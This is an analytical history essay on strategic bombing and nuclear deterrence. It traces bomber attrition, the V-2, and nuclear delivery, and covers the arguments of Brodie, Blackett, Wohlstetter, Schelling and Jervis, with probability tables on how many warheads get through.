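Bombers could fly over an army, but they had to get past fighters and anti-aircraft guns. One aircraft's load of ordinary explosive did little damage to a large city, so a campaign depended on the same planes and crews flying repeated missions. Brodie and colleagues wrote that roughly 90 per cent of the planes had to return from each strike for a campaign to be worthwhile. Otherwise the bomber force might shrink faster than the enemy's capacity to fight. In a footnote, they cautioned against taking the figure too literally. War correspondents had popularized it, and the losses an air force can bear also depend on how fast it can replace planes and crews, how willing the crews are to continue, and how much the damage is worth.

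Losses compound with each sortie (one flight by one aircraft). If the chance of failing to return is *r* every time, the chance of surviving *n* sorties is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. American bomber crews flying from Britain in 1943 had to complete 25 missions before they could go home.

| Losses per sortie | Chance of surviving 25 sorties | Average sorties per aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 100 |
| 5% | 28% | 20 |
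| 10% | 7% | 10 |
| 18% | 0.7% | 5.6 |
| 27% | 0.04% | 3.7 |

At a loss rate of 10 per cent per sortie, an aircraft that carries two tons of bombs delivers about 20 tons before it is lost. Even by Douhet's generous figures, that is enough for only one of his half-kilometre circles.

Defenders could therefore do very well without stopping most of the bombers. If they shot down one in ten on every raid, they might end the campaign. Baldwin was more or less right that the bomber would get through, but a campaign could continue only if enough bombers also returned.

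The last two rows of the table show the American raids on Schweinfurt, which made about half of Germany's ball bearings. On 17 August 1943 the Americans sent 200 B-17 bombers and lost 36. The raid cut the plants' output in September to 35 per cent of its earlier level. On 14 October the Americans sent 228 bombers, beyond the range of their escorting fighters, and lost 62. Another 138 came back damaged, and only 28 came back undamaged. Three raids with losses at that rate would have destroyed about three-fifths of the force. The Americans suspended deep raids without escorts, and resumed deep raids in strength only when they had fighters that could go all the way. In the first months of 1944 those fighters beat the German fighter force over Germany.

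Churchill had expected something like this. In March 1933 he told the Commons that between states with equal air forces it "would not pay" to use one's strength against non-combatants and open towns, according to the National Churchill Museum's *Churchill and the “Flying Peril,” 1913-1955*. An air force that did so would leave the enemy's aircraft free to fight it and to bomb its own country.

The attackers also suffered heavy losses in the air. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey counted 158,546 American and British airmen lost in action, about one for every two German civilians it estimated were killed. Many of those airmen were supporting armies or hunting submarines, so the ratio overstates the losses from bombing cities. Still, these losses don't fit well with Schelling's picture of a coercer who can hurt people at will.

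The bombing became heavy only late in the war. The Royal Air Force dropped 16,000 tons in 1940, 46,000 in 1941 and 676,000 in 1944. By the time the Allies were bombing on anything like Douhet's scale, Germany was losing control of its sky, and in the second half of 1944 Allied armies were advancing on it from both sides. As with the blockade, the worst harm came together with military defeat, so their effects on Germany's ability and will to keep fighting are very hard to separate.

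### A rocket that no one could stop

Germany eventually built a weapon that needed no air battle, the V-2 rocket, which climbed to about fifty miles and came down faster than sound, without warning. The British had learned to shoot down most of the slower V-1 flying bombs by the end of August 1944, but they had no defence against the V-2. It was too inaccurate for military targets and could hit only something as big as a city. Schelling treats it as a fairly pure case of a weapon for hurting people, and one that could have served to stop the war before Germany lost it. The Germans called it a weapon of vengeance, which suggests they were less interested in using it to bargain.

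The V-2 had plenty of range but lacked, in Schelling's words, "a punitive payload worth carrying". According to Gruen's *Preemptive Defense* (1998), the warhead weighed 2,200 pounds, of which 1,650 were explosive. In early 1942 the head of the programme, Walter Dornberger, proposed to Hitler that Germany fire 5,000 rockets a year at Britain. That would have delivered some 5,000 tons, less than 1 per cent of what the Royal Air Force dropped in 1944. Hitler later wanted more than a hundred rockets a day, which would still have delivered only about a twentieth of the RAF's 1944 tonnage. The rockets were not ready until September 1944, and over the following seven months they killed about 2,700 people in Britain, and more in Belgium. Brodie and colleagues doubted whether the economic damage even equalled what Germany had spent on developing, building and firing them.

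Before the rockets flew, the Allies could not be sure of this. Gruen writes that they had to prepare for unusually powerful explosives, poison gas, and perhaps biological or even nuclear warheads. They diverted a substantial part of their bombing to the factories, stores and launching sites of the two V-weapons. This diversion was probably the V-2's greatest effect, and it came from uncertainty about what the rocket would carry.

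The V-2 could fly over an undefeated army, but it too depended on the German army to hold its launch sites. Its range was about 220 miles, so Germany could hit London only from the coast of France or the Low Countries. When Allied troops took that ground in 1944 and 1945, the launching crews had to pull back until London was out of range.

### Getting within range of Japan

The United States had a similar problem in the Pacific, where it had a very good bomber but no suitable base for it. When B-29s first bombed Japan from China in June 1944, each carried about thirty tons of fuel and only two tons of bombs. Brodie and colleagues point out that cutting the distance by a quarter, and the fuel with it, could triple or quadruple the bomb load, since each plane would need about seven and a half tons less fuel.

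American forces captured the Mariana Islands that summer, after heavy fighting on land and a large naval battle. The islands were some 300 miles closer to Japan than the Chinese bases, and ships could supply them easily. Iwo Jima and Okinawa, captured in 1945, gave damaged B-29s a place to land and escort fighters a base. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, B-29s dropped 147,000 of the 160,800 tons of bombs that fell on Japan's home islands. B-29s based in China dropped only about 800 of those 147,000 tons, and those based in the Marianas dropped nearly all the rest.

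Japan received less than an eighth of the bomb tonnage that fell on Germany, but its cities burned more easily and its air defences were much weaker. On the night of 9 March 1945 about 300 B-29s set fire to eastern Tokyo and killed at least 80,000 people, a toll comparable to Hiroshima's. Conventional bombing could therefore do harm on a nuclear scale in one night. But the Americans had first spent three years fighting their way across the Pacific. Schelling allows that blockade and bombing might have been enough to defeat Japan once ordinary military action had brought the aircraft within range. The bombing followed a victory at sea and in the air, whatever part it played in Japan's surrender.

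### A gradual change in reach

Bombing met the condition of control reasonably well, at least on the coercer's side, because a government can keep its bombers at home, send them out, and stop them the day the enemy gives in. Neither the Allies nor the Germans made much use of this control, because neither side offered terms the other could accept.

Whether a bombing force survived depended on who was winning. British airfields and aircraft factories lasted through 1940, so Britain could still retaliate, whereas German bombers and rocket crews lost their bases or their fuel as the war turned against Germany. A country that was losing badly could not count on keeping its power to hurt, so bombing fell far short of meeting the half of Schelling's conclusion that concerns the losing side.

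Reach improved gradually. German airships and aeroplanes bombed London in the First World War, the bombers of 1940 could hurt a city badly if they got past its fighters, and by 1944 fighters could not stop the V-2. Judged by reach alone, decoupling would have seemed to arrive slowly over about thirty years. The weight of each successful attack improved much less. Douhet's bombers of 1921 carried two tons each, and the V-2 carried one. An air force could make up for this only with thousands of sorties, which required it to win an air battle and often to capture bases as well. Schelling says that aircraft could not make coercive violence decisive in Europe "on a tolerable time schedule" while they carried only conventional explosives and incendiaries.

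The bombing of 1940 to 1945 therefore supports a narrower form of his claim about nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons greatly increased the destruction that one vehicle could deliver, but vehicles that could reliably reach people behind an undefeated army already existed, and the idea of hurting those people was familiar by 1921.

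## How nuclear weapons removed the need for victory

After Hiroshima, some US Army Air Forces officers told the press that two days of routine raids with ordinary bombs could have done the same damage. In his opening chapter of *The Absolute Weapon*, Bernard Brodie agreed, but pointed out that those raids would have taken at least 500 bomber sorties, and that the same 500 bombers carrying atomic bombs could have destroyed 500 cities like Hiroshima in those two days. In the book, he and his colleagues worked out how such an increase in the destructive power of one aircraft's load would affect range, losses and defence.

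The officers were right that the bomb was wasteful. It released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, but a bomb's radius of destruction grows with the cube root of its energy, so the area it destroys grows only with the two-thirds power. One 20,000-ton explosion therefore wrecks about as much ground as 20,000^(2/3), or roughly 740, well-spaced one-ton explosions. The War Department's *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* (1947) gives a similar figure of 800 to 900 tons. Spread over 500 sorties, that tonnage is a little under two tons per aircraft, about what Douhet had assumed in 1921. The atomic bomb wasted more than 95 per cent of its energy compared with small bombs, but this hardly mattered because one aircraft could carry it.

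### Aircraft that did not have to return

An ordinary bomber needed fuel to get home, a reserve for bad winds or combat, armour, guns, and enough bombs to justify the trip. Brodie and colleagues estimated that these needs cut its useful range to less than a quarter of the distance it could fly non-stop. An aircraft that could fly 6,000 miles could therefore sustain a bombing campaign only against targets well under 1,500 miles away.

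One atomic bomb did enough damage to justify losing the aircraft and, by what Brodie called the "callously utilitarian" standards of military bookkeeping, the crew. Japan's use of kamikaze pilots had recently shown that a government might accept such losses. In April 1942 the Americans had accepted losing the aircraft, though not the crews, when they launched sixteen bombers at Japan from an aircraft carrier, knowing they would get none of the planes back. The whole raid delivered sixteen tons of ordinary bombs.

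A bomber on a one-way mission can attack targets almost as far away as it can fly. In November 1945 a B-29 flew almost 8,200 miles from Guam to Washington and landed with about 300 gallons of fuel left. The flight was only a rough guide to the range of a real attack, because the plane carried no guns, armour or bombsights, and an attack would have needed some of these.

Brodie concluded that any world power could now, from its own territory, destroy the cities of any other. President Truman and several naval leaders still said that the United States would first have to seize bases near the enemy, as it had seized the Marianas. Brodie thought the Pacific war was a misleading guide, though he granted that nearby bases would still help in bad weather and in any follow-up invasion. By April 1947 the War Department also accepted that aircraft could already make one-way trips to American targets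 from distant parts of the globe. An attacker with atomic bombs could therefore skip the kind of island campaign that preceded the bombing of Japan.

### Losing nine bombs out of ten

General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, argued that an attacker would still need air superiority because bombs were so expensive that nearly every one had to reach its target. That was reasonable in August 1945. The United States had spent about $2 billion, so if that had produced twenty bombs, each had cost $100 million, about as much as a battleship. But most of the money had gone into factories that could keep making bombs. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, expected the cost per bomb to fall to about $1 million.

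Brodie and colleagues thought that after ten or fifteen years of production a great power might have 5,000 bombs. The American stockpile held about 50 bombs in 1948 and passed 5,000 in 1957. If 500 hits would practically eliminate the enemy's industry, an attacker with 5,000 bombs could lose nine in ten and still succeed. Defenders had been able to end a conventional bombing campaign by shooting down one aircraft in ten, but in a nuclear attack they could shoot down nine in ten and lose their cities anyway.

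Brodie also imagined 3,000 bombers, each carrying one atomic bomb and flying separately, attacking most of the 92 American cities with more than 100,000 people. He thought few of the targeted cities might escape, even with 9,000 fighters on alert. A rough calculation supports him. If the bombers split equally among all 92 cities, about 33 head for each. If each bomber has a 90 per cent chance of being shot down, there is about a 3 per cent chance that none reaches a given city, so about three cities escape. Even if the defenders stop 99 per cent of the bombers, bombs fall on about 26 cities.

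A side had air superiority when its enemy was losing more than it could sustain and it was not, even if some enemy aircraft still got through. Off Okinawa in 1945, the Japanese lost more than 4,000 aircraft in two months, yet they sank or damaged 253 American warships. Brodie argued that an air force able to destroy a country's cities has the benefits of commanding the air, whatever its losses. He also thought a lead in the number of bombs was worth less than it seemed. If 2,000 bombs are enough to ruin either country, the side with 6,000 gains little from the other 4,000.

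### Ninety-seven out of 101

The British defence against the V-1 flying bomb shows that a good defence could still be useless against atomic weapons. TIME's *The Score for Robots* reports the figures that Duncan Sandys, who was in charge of the defence, gave in September 1944. The Germans had launched 8,000 V-1s in 80 days. Fighters shot down 1,900 of them and anti-aircraft guns 1,500, while 2,300 reached British targets and killed 5,817 people, or between two and three for each bomb that arrived. The share of bombs that got through fell from a third in the first week to 9 per cent in the last.

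Defending a city had always meant stopping most of what the enemy sent and absorbing the rest. London could absorb the V-1s that got through because each did so little damage. On the defenders' best day, 28 August 1944, they shot down 97 of the 101 V-1s that approached England, and the other four reached London. Brodie and colleagues remark that if those four had been atomic bombs, the surviving Londoners would not have considered the record good.

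Let *p* be the chance of stopping each carrier and *n* the number of carriers. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping them all is *pⁿ*. For 28 August this gives (97/101)¹⁰¹, or about 1.7 per cent. For an even chance of stopping all 101, *p* would have to be 0.5^(1/101), or about 99.3 per cent.

| Share of carriers stopped | Average number getting through, of 101 | Chance that none gets through |
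|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25 | practically zero |
| 90% | 10 | 0.002% |
| 96% (28 August 1944) | 4 | 1.7% |
| 99% | 1 | 36% |
| 99.3% | 0.7 | about 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 96 to 99.3 per cent sounds like a small improvement, but it means letting through only about a sixth as many.

The independence assumption leaves out the radar and weather that all the defenders share. Whatever lets one carrier through will probably let others through as well. Suppose the defence stops all 101 on half the days and misses eight on the other half. The average is still four a day, but the chance of a perfect day is now 50 per cent instead of 1.7. The formula can therefore greatly underestimate the chance of a perfect day. London would still not have been safe for long, because the chance of ten perfect days in a row would be less than one in a thousand.

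The formula also overstates the defenders' chances because it leaves out other factors. Many carriers arriving together may overwhelm guns that could have stopped them one at a time, so *p* may fall as *n* rises. The 96 per cent also comes from the defenders' best day, against pilotless machines that could only fly straight.

The same defence would have about a two-in-three chance of stopping every carrier if there were ten instead of 101. A good air defence was therefore still worth having in the late 1940s, when atomic bombs were scarce.

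In October 1945 Admiral Chester Nimitz said that there had never yet been a weapon against which man could not devise a counter-weapon or a defence. Brodie replied that people usually called a defence an answer when it only made the weapon less effective. After the First World War the British thought that underwater sound detection and depth charges had answered the submarine. Yet in the Second World War, German submarines that were only slightly improved helped sink more than 23 million tons of shipping. A country can survive the losses from submarines that get past a partial defence, but atomic bombs that got through would still destroy its cities.

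Brodie also considered an attack without aircraft. The chemist Harold Urey had reportedly warned that an enemy could put twenty bombs in trunks and leave them at the main railway stations of twenty American cities. Brodie thought the bomb was too heavy and intricate for this to be easy, and if the police found even one trunk, the victim would have clear warning. Smuggling would let an attacker avoid the victim's army and air force, but the bombs would have to stay hidden until the attacker was ready.

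### Blackett's objection

The most forceful objection to all this came from the British physicist Patrick Blackett. According to Fowler's *P.M.S. Blackett*, he had been a naval officer in the First World War and a pioneer of operational research, the scientific study of military operations, in the Second. In 1948, the year he won the Nobel Prize, he published *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy*, which argues that atomic bombs of the kind then available would not quickly win a war against a large country.

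Torrey's *Letter on Blackett's Book* (*Physics Today*, April 1949) quotes Blackett's central calculation. The Allies had dropped 1.3 million tons of ordinary bombs on Germany "without decisive result". Blackett assumed that about 400 improved atomic bombs would do the same material damage. The number needed would grow with a country's area and population, so a decisive attack on the Soviet Union would take thousands. Hansen's *Fear and the Bomb* (1949) quotes his conclusion that a long struggle on land would follow the bombing.

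Blackett's figures make each improved bomb equal to about 3,250 tons of ordinary bombs, nearly four times what the War Department allowed for a bomb with a yield of 20,000 tons, so he was not belittling the bomb. His case rests on the fact that Germany held out and on the assumption that a bigger country needs more bombs.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, reviewing the book, added that bombers attacking the United States or the Soviet Union would have to cross hundreds of miles where radar could detect them and fighters attack them. He thought the bomb could not be decisive against either country but could be against Britain, where more people lived close together and the defenders would have fewer chances to intercept the bombers.

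Others gave much lower numbers. William Laurence, a science reporter for the *New York Times*, thought fifty bombs would be enough. He allowed one for each of forty Soviet cities with more than 200,000 people, and ten more for the larger cities and the oil fields of the Caucasus. In September 1945 American planners had estimated they would need 204 bombs for 66 cities, according to Business Insider's *The Pentagon Estimated That 204 Atomic Bombs Could Destroy The Soviet Union*. The estimates differed partly because Laurence and the planners were counting cities to destroy, while Blackett was asking what it would take to defeat a government that might fight on without its cities.

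Torrey, who had helped write part of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, thought Blackett had misread it. The Survey concluded that air power had been decisive against Germany. Ten plants made 80 per cent of Germany's aviation fuel. After the Allies began attacking these plants in May 1944, the German air force's monthly fuel use fell from 195,000 tons to 41,000 by November. Torrey also objected to scaling by size, because a large country may have no more vital plants than a small one, just as an elephant has no more hearts than a mouse. This is a good objection, but the attacker has to know which plants are vital. The Allies took years to find out in Germany, and they knew far less about the Soviet Union.

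Blackett also assumed that causing the same destruction much faster would not change the result much, which other reviewers questioned. Germany had suffered its 1.3 million tons of bombs over five years and had repaired much of the damage between raids. Brodie thought nuclear weapons mainly changed how quickly the violence could happen, since ordinary bombs could destroy a city just as thoroughly. Nobody could settle the question from experience, because no great power had ever lost most of its cities in a day.

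Part of the argument was about what "decisive" meant. The Spectator's *Russia and the Bomb* (1948) agreed with Blackett that a few bombs would not end a war against a major power unless it was already badly shaken. But its reviewer doubted that the Allies would have dared to land in Normandy, where they had to bring all their stores ashore in one small area, if they had known the Germans had even two or three bombs. There has probably never been a decisive weapon in the sense of one that can conquer an equal country unaided, but the atomic bomb had a better claim than any other weapon to be decisive in the sense of tipping the scales between equals.

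In *Blackett's Analysis of the Issues* (1949), the physicist Philip Morrison accepts Blackett's main thesis and agrees that even a thousand bombs would not by themselves decide a major war. He still insists that there is no defence against the bomb. He explains that Blackett was writing about production and territory, whereas the atomic scientists had been writing about what the bomb would do to people and their homes. A country might be able to win a war after losing its cities, but its army would not have protected the people who lived in them.

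Blackett's argument therefore casts little doubt on the claim that nuclear weapons let a state hurt an enemy before winning, but more on the claim that the harm would be decisive. His reasoning implies that the Soviet government could have lost forty cities and fought on. If so, the bombs of 1948 could not yet do enough harm to be decisive, at least against the largest countries.

### Hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles

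In November 1952 the United States tested a thermonuclear device, which uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of light atoms and so releases far more energy than fission alone. The explosion destroyed a small Pacific island and left a crater more than a mile across. In July the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, had estimated that the Soviet Union could stop American industry from mobilizing for years by dropping just fifty such weapons, even with little skill in choosing or hitting targets. At worst, the United States would be unable to carry on a war at all.

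A bomb of 5 megatons, or 5 million tons of TNT, has 250 times the energy of the Nagasaki bomb. It wrecks about 40 times the area under the two-thirds rule, so fifty such bombs cover about as much ground as 2,000 Nagasaki bombs. The comparison is rough, since much of the extra area would lie outside any city. Still, even if Blackett was right about needing thousands of the early bombs, fifty aircraft could now cause similar damage.

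Brodie (1957) writes in *Implications of Nuclear Weapons in Total War* that fission bombs were powerful, but an attacker still seemed to need a substantial number of them to be sure of winning. Air defence therefore had some purpose, and strategists still had to think about a real struggle for command of the air, as Douhet had. Hydrogen bombs threatened to remove even that struggle. Brodie estimated that either superpower's economic strength lay in fifty or fewer cities on a narrow count, and certainly no more than 200. The leading 54 American metropolitan areas held 65 million people and more than 60 per cent of the country's industrial capital.

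This also made the quarrel over vital plants much less important, because an attacker who destroys the whole city doesn't need to know which factory makes the aviation fuel. An American test in March 1954 then showed that radioactive dust could kill people outside the target area. The test spread dangerous and even lethal dust over thousands of square miles, reaching 200 miles or more downwind.

Bigger bombs also made it possible to use much less accurate carriers. RAND calculated the chance that one bomb would destroy a fairly soft target, such as an oil refinery or an aircraft factory:

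| Bomb | Half land within 3,000 feet | Half land within 8,000 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons | 60% | 13% |
| 5 megatons | 100% | 80% |
| 25 megatons | 100% | 100% |

These figures fit the formula 1 − 2^−(*R*/*c*)², which gives the chance that a bomb lands within a distance *R* of its aiming point if half the bombs land within a distance *c* and the misses scatter evenly in all directions. Here *R* is the greatest distance at which the bomb still destroys the target, about 3,600 feet for 150 kilotons and 11,500 feet for 5 megatons. A missile that lands within five miles of its aiming point only half the time has about a 1 per cent chance of destroying the factory with the smaller warhead, and about 12 per cent with the larger. Against a large city, the missile hardly needs to be more accurate than that.

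The V-2 had been impossible to stop but carried too little explosive to matter. Putting a hydrogen warhead on a long-range missile removed that limit. The Soviet Union flew a missile over intercontinental distance in August 1957, a month after Brodie's paper. Such a missile crossed Haldane's hundreds of miles of defended territory too high and too fast for fighters to catch. Defenders would have to destroy missiles before launch or invent a way to shoot them down.

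According to The Spectator (1956), Blackett had changed his assessment and now thought a global war most unlikely, because both sides had nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them, and each was too afraid of the other's retaliation to start one.

### What was new, according to Schelling

In *The Diplomacy of Violence* Schelling asks what nuclear weapons changed. He doesn't think they changed the number of people a state could kill, since even killing a defenceless people with ice picks would not have strained the American economy. In 1945 the American army probably had enough rifle bullets to kill everybody in the world, and could easily have bought more if it did not.

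Killing tens of millions of people without nuclear weapons takes a long time. The victors would have to keep killing day after day, when the fury of the war had passed and they no longer had a reason. Nuclear weapons could compress the catastrophe "within the span of time that a man can stay awake". Schelling compares this with the Crusaders at Jerusalem in 1099, who in the heat of the moment burned things they might have carried away if they had stopped to think. He could imagine the United States killing 200 million Russians in a war of his own day, but not 80 million Japanese in the Second World War.

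The speed of nuclear war also changed who made the decisions. A war that lasts for years gives governments time to consult, reconsider their aims and discuss terms. When a war could be over in hours, a few people at the centre have to decide, perhaps by setting off plans already programmed into computers, and there may be no chance to interrupt those plans for political discussion.

Schelling accepts that a slow war can still be senseless. The governments of the First World War had plenty of time to stop after the Battle of the Marne in 1914, but the killing went on as mechanically as if computers had been in charge. He also thinks a nuclear war could be slow. If each side could drop only one bomb a day, he suggests, the war would look more like terroristic guerrilla warfare on an enormous scale.

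The change in sequence matters most for his argument about victory. Earlier wars usually ended before the winner inflicted the worst violence it could, because the loser surrendered first. In the American Civil War, the North could hope that the South would have to stop fighting well before its society was destroyed. An all-out nuclear war might reverse this order. If a state can disable the enemy's forces only by virtually destroying the enemy's country, the destruction comes before victory, and the winner has almost nothing left to spare.

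A state that destroyed everything at the start of a war would lose its power to coerce, because the victim could no longer save its cities by giving in. Any restraint must therefore come during the war, whereas in earlier wars the victor could wait until the enemy had surrendered.

In June 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed restraint of this kind. The United States would aim at the enemy's military forces rather than its civilians, to give it the strongest possible incentive to spare American cities. McNamara described this as much the same approach countries had taken to conventional war. Schelling thought the policy sensible but the description quite wrong. The armies of the two world wars had fought each other first because they had no choice. Under McNamara's plan, the United States could destroy Soviet cities from the first day but would leave them standing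 so that it could keep threatening them.

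## When the weapon can be destroyed before it is used

McNamara wanted American missiles to aim first at Soviet forces. Strategists use the term counterforce for attacks meant to destroy an opponent's weapons before the opponent can use them. Much of Schelling's argument would fail if such an attack could destroy all of those weapons, because the attacker could then threaten the enemy's cities at no risk to its own. A state's power to hurt would once again depend on a contest of strength, though between weapons instead of armies.

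Schelling raises this objection himself in *The Diplomacy of Violence*. Two gunfighters in a Western town can each kill the other, but perhaps only the slower one dies. Less deadly guns might make both men more careful, since a wounded man could still shoot back. Nuclear weapons are so efficient that they could be ideal for starting a war, if a surprise attack left the enemy unable to strike back. Schelling also considers the opposite case, in which the weapons are hard to hit and not very effective against each other, so neither side has any reason to hurry.

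A later passage of *Arms and Influence*, quoted in Isegoria's blog post *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026), describes how people imagined a counterforce war. Both sides would spare the cities at first and try to disarm each other. The advantage would go to the side with the better arsenal, reconnaissance, speed and luck. This phase would end when one side ran out of weapons or targets, or when destroying an enemy weapon used up too many of its own. The threat to the cities would come afterwards. This is very close to the two stages Powell found in older wars.

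### Wohlstetter's ten bombers

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, thought it was much too comfortable to assume, as many people did by the late 1950s, that two countries with hydrogen bombs could not attack each other. Oppenheimer had compared them to two scorpions in a bottle. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1959) distinguished the ability to strike first from the ability to strike back after an attack. Only the second deters a surprise attack, and the number of weapons on each side is a poor guide to it, because one outmoded atomic bomb dropped from an obsolete bomber might destroy a great many supersonic jets and missiles on the ground.

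The journalist Richard Rovere imagined the Russians with ten thousand warheads, each on its own missile, and the Americans with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. He thought only an insane adventurer would attack even with that advantage. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would probably never take off. Even at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the crater, each would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. With a thousand missiles for each shelter, each missile needs only about a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying its target to produce that figure, since 0.986¹⁰⁰⁰ is about one in a million.

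Wohlstetter also criticized Blackett, who had become optimistic about the balance of terror. In his 1956 calculations, Blackett assumed that nobody could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. This was wrong, but the truth was secret when he wrote. Secrecy still makes it difficult for people outside government to judge whether an arsenal would survive an attack.

In Wohlstetter's account, a retaliatory force has to clear six hurdles. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. The losses compound, so a force that loses half its remaining weapons at each of the last five hurdles ends up with only 3 per cent. The attack can also stop the whole force at once by killing the people who could order retaliation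 or by cutting their communications.

Buying more bombers was a poor answer. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, cost about $500 million over five years. One Soviet missile costing perhaps $16 million might destroy the squadron on an unprotected base. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter estimated the attacker's cost advantage at about ten to one or better.

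He still thought that the United States could, with effort, keep a force able to strike back. A government can protect weapons much more easily than cities, because it can bury them, scatter them or keep them moving, and only some of them need to survive. Schelling's claim depends heavily on this difference, because neither side would have much power to hurt the other if cities were as easy to protect as missiles.

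### Hiding, burying and moving

In the 1940s American forces had fought across the Pacific to get bombers closer to Japan. By the 1950s bases close to the enemy had become a liability. Wohlstetter estimated that the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power against nearby bases as it could at intercontinental range. The US Air Force had therefore brought many of its bombers home early in the decade and kept the overseas bases mainly for refuelling.

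Keeping bombers in the air would also protect them, but each American bomber flew for about 31 of the 732 hours in a month, or 4 per cent of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs. Many people wrongly believed that a third of the force was always aloft and ready for combat.

Submarines were more promising, because an attacker would have to find all of them at about the same time. Polaris, the American submarine-launched missile then in development, looked very likely to survive an attack but less likely to clear some of the other hurdles. An enemy might jam communications with the submarines or destroy the communication centres. The missiles were small, with little room for decoys to confuse the defences. Five half-megaton warheads might kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000, but about sixty would be needed if the city had good blast shelters.

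Engineers can also put a missile in a silo, an underground shaft built to withstand blast, so that an attacking warhead has to land close by to destroy it. Because of the cube-root rule, halving the average miss distance helps the attacker as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Silos protected missiles well when long-range missiles were inaccurate.

A mobile launcher's survival depends on the attacker's information being out of date. Suppose a lorry carrying a missile drives off at 50 kilometres an hour, and half an hour passes between the attacker's last sighting and the explosion. The lorry could be anywhere within 25 kilometres of where it was seen. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs at least (25/3)², or about 70, warheads to cover the circle. If better surveillance cuts the delay to six minutes, the radius shrinks to 5 kilometres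 and the minimum falls to about three warheads. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, which makes the attacker's job easier.

Governments usually combine these methods. The United States kept bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. According to Wirtz, it designed each of the three to be able to kill 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 70 per cent of Soviet industry, even after a Soviet attack. The United States could therefore still carry out its threat if two of the three failed completely.

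### How many warheads land

A simple formula combines the two hurdles that matter most in the modern debate:

warheads landing = stock × share surviving the attack × share passing the defences.

Suppose a country has 100 warheads, 10 per cent of them survive a first strike, and the attacker's defences intercept half of the survivors. Then 100 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 5 warheads land. The attacker has destroyed or intercepted 95 per cent of the arsenal and may still lose five cities. If only 3 per cent survive and the defences intercept 80 per cent of those, the expected number of warheads that land is 100 × 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.6.

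The figure of 0.6 is the average number of warheads that would land over many imagined wars. If each of the 100 warheads has the same independent chance of getting through, there is about a 45 per cent chance that at least one lands, so even an attacker with near-perfect weapons would run a serious risk of losing a city.

Forces with the same average can also pose very different risks. Suppose all 100 warheads are on one submarine, which has a 3 per cent chance of escaping. The average number that land is still 0.6, but in 97 wars out of 100 none do, and in the other three about twenty do. A cautious government might judge those odds quite differently from a reckless one.

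The size of the stock matters a good deal. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected China to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. The table applies the second case's percentages to stocks of those sizes. These percentages are only illustrative, and a real attacker would find them harder to achieve against a larger force.

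| Stock | Average number landing | Chance that at least one lands |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 350 | 2.1 | 88% |
| 700 | 4.2 | 99% |
| 1,500 | 9 | over 99.9% |

### Why superiority might be worth very little

The political scientist Robert Jervis thought that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could any longer escape retaliation by the other. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he follows Brodie and Schelling in holding that what matters about these weapons is "mutual kill", not overkill. He distinguishes two ways to win a war. A country may come out better off than it went in, or better off than if it had made the concessions that would have avoided the war. Britain and France won the Second World War only in the second sense, since surrendering to the Nazis would have been worse. Jervis argues that nobody could win an all-out nuclear war in either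 sense.

American officials often used a different standard. In a secret 1972 memorandum, the White House asked for enough forces to ensure that the United States would come out of a nuclear war in noticeably better shape than the Soviet Union. Jervis calls this standard apolitical because it leaves out whether the winner would regret having fought. Losing 60 million people while the enemy loses 100 million is better than the reverse, but hardly any political aim would justify losing 60 million.

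In Powell's terms, if both sides can still punish each other after a first strike and neither can limit the damage much, a larger arsenal adds to a punitive capability that was already more than sufficient but does not increase defensive capability. The outcome of a crisis then depends mostly on which government is willing to take the greater risk.

All of this assumes that both arsenals would survive an attack. Charles Glaser defends the assumption in Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of essays written thirty years after Jervis's main book on the subject. Thermonuclear weapons are very destructive and, for a rich country, fairly cheap. Most of what keeps a modern society going is concentrated in somewhere between tens and a few hundred targets. A government can also base its weapons in several kinds of place. An attacker would therefore have to destroy an extraordinarily high share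 of them to prevent devastating retaliation. During the Cold War each superpower deployed about 10,000 long-range warheads, so an attacker who destroyed 99 per cent would have left the other side with about 100.

### Better accuracy and better sensors

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think technology has been eroding this protection, and they summarize their case in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). They estimate that the chance of a warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo rose from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent by 2017. If the formula that fitted RAND's figures for factories also holds for silos, an attacker would need either to cut the typical miss distance to about a fifth or to make the warhead 120 times as powerful to achieve that increase.

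The effect on a whole campaign is even larger. If each warhead independently has a 9 per cent chance of destroying a silo, an attacker that wants a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 silos needs 49 warheads per silo, or 9,800 in all. If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance, the attacker needs two per silo, or 400 in all. Even then, two silos survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13 per cent. Like London's defenders against the V-1, the attacker needs more than a very good average. The victim might also launch its missiles before the warheads arrive.

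Lieber and Press argue that hiding weapons has become harder too. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster. Submarines were not always safe even in the Cold War, when the United States for periods trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

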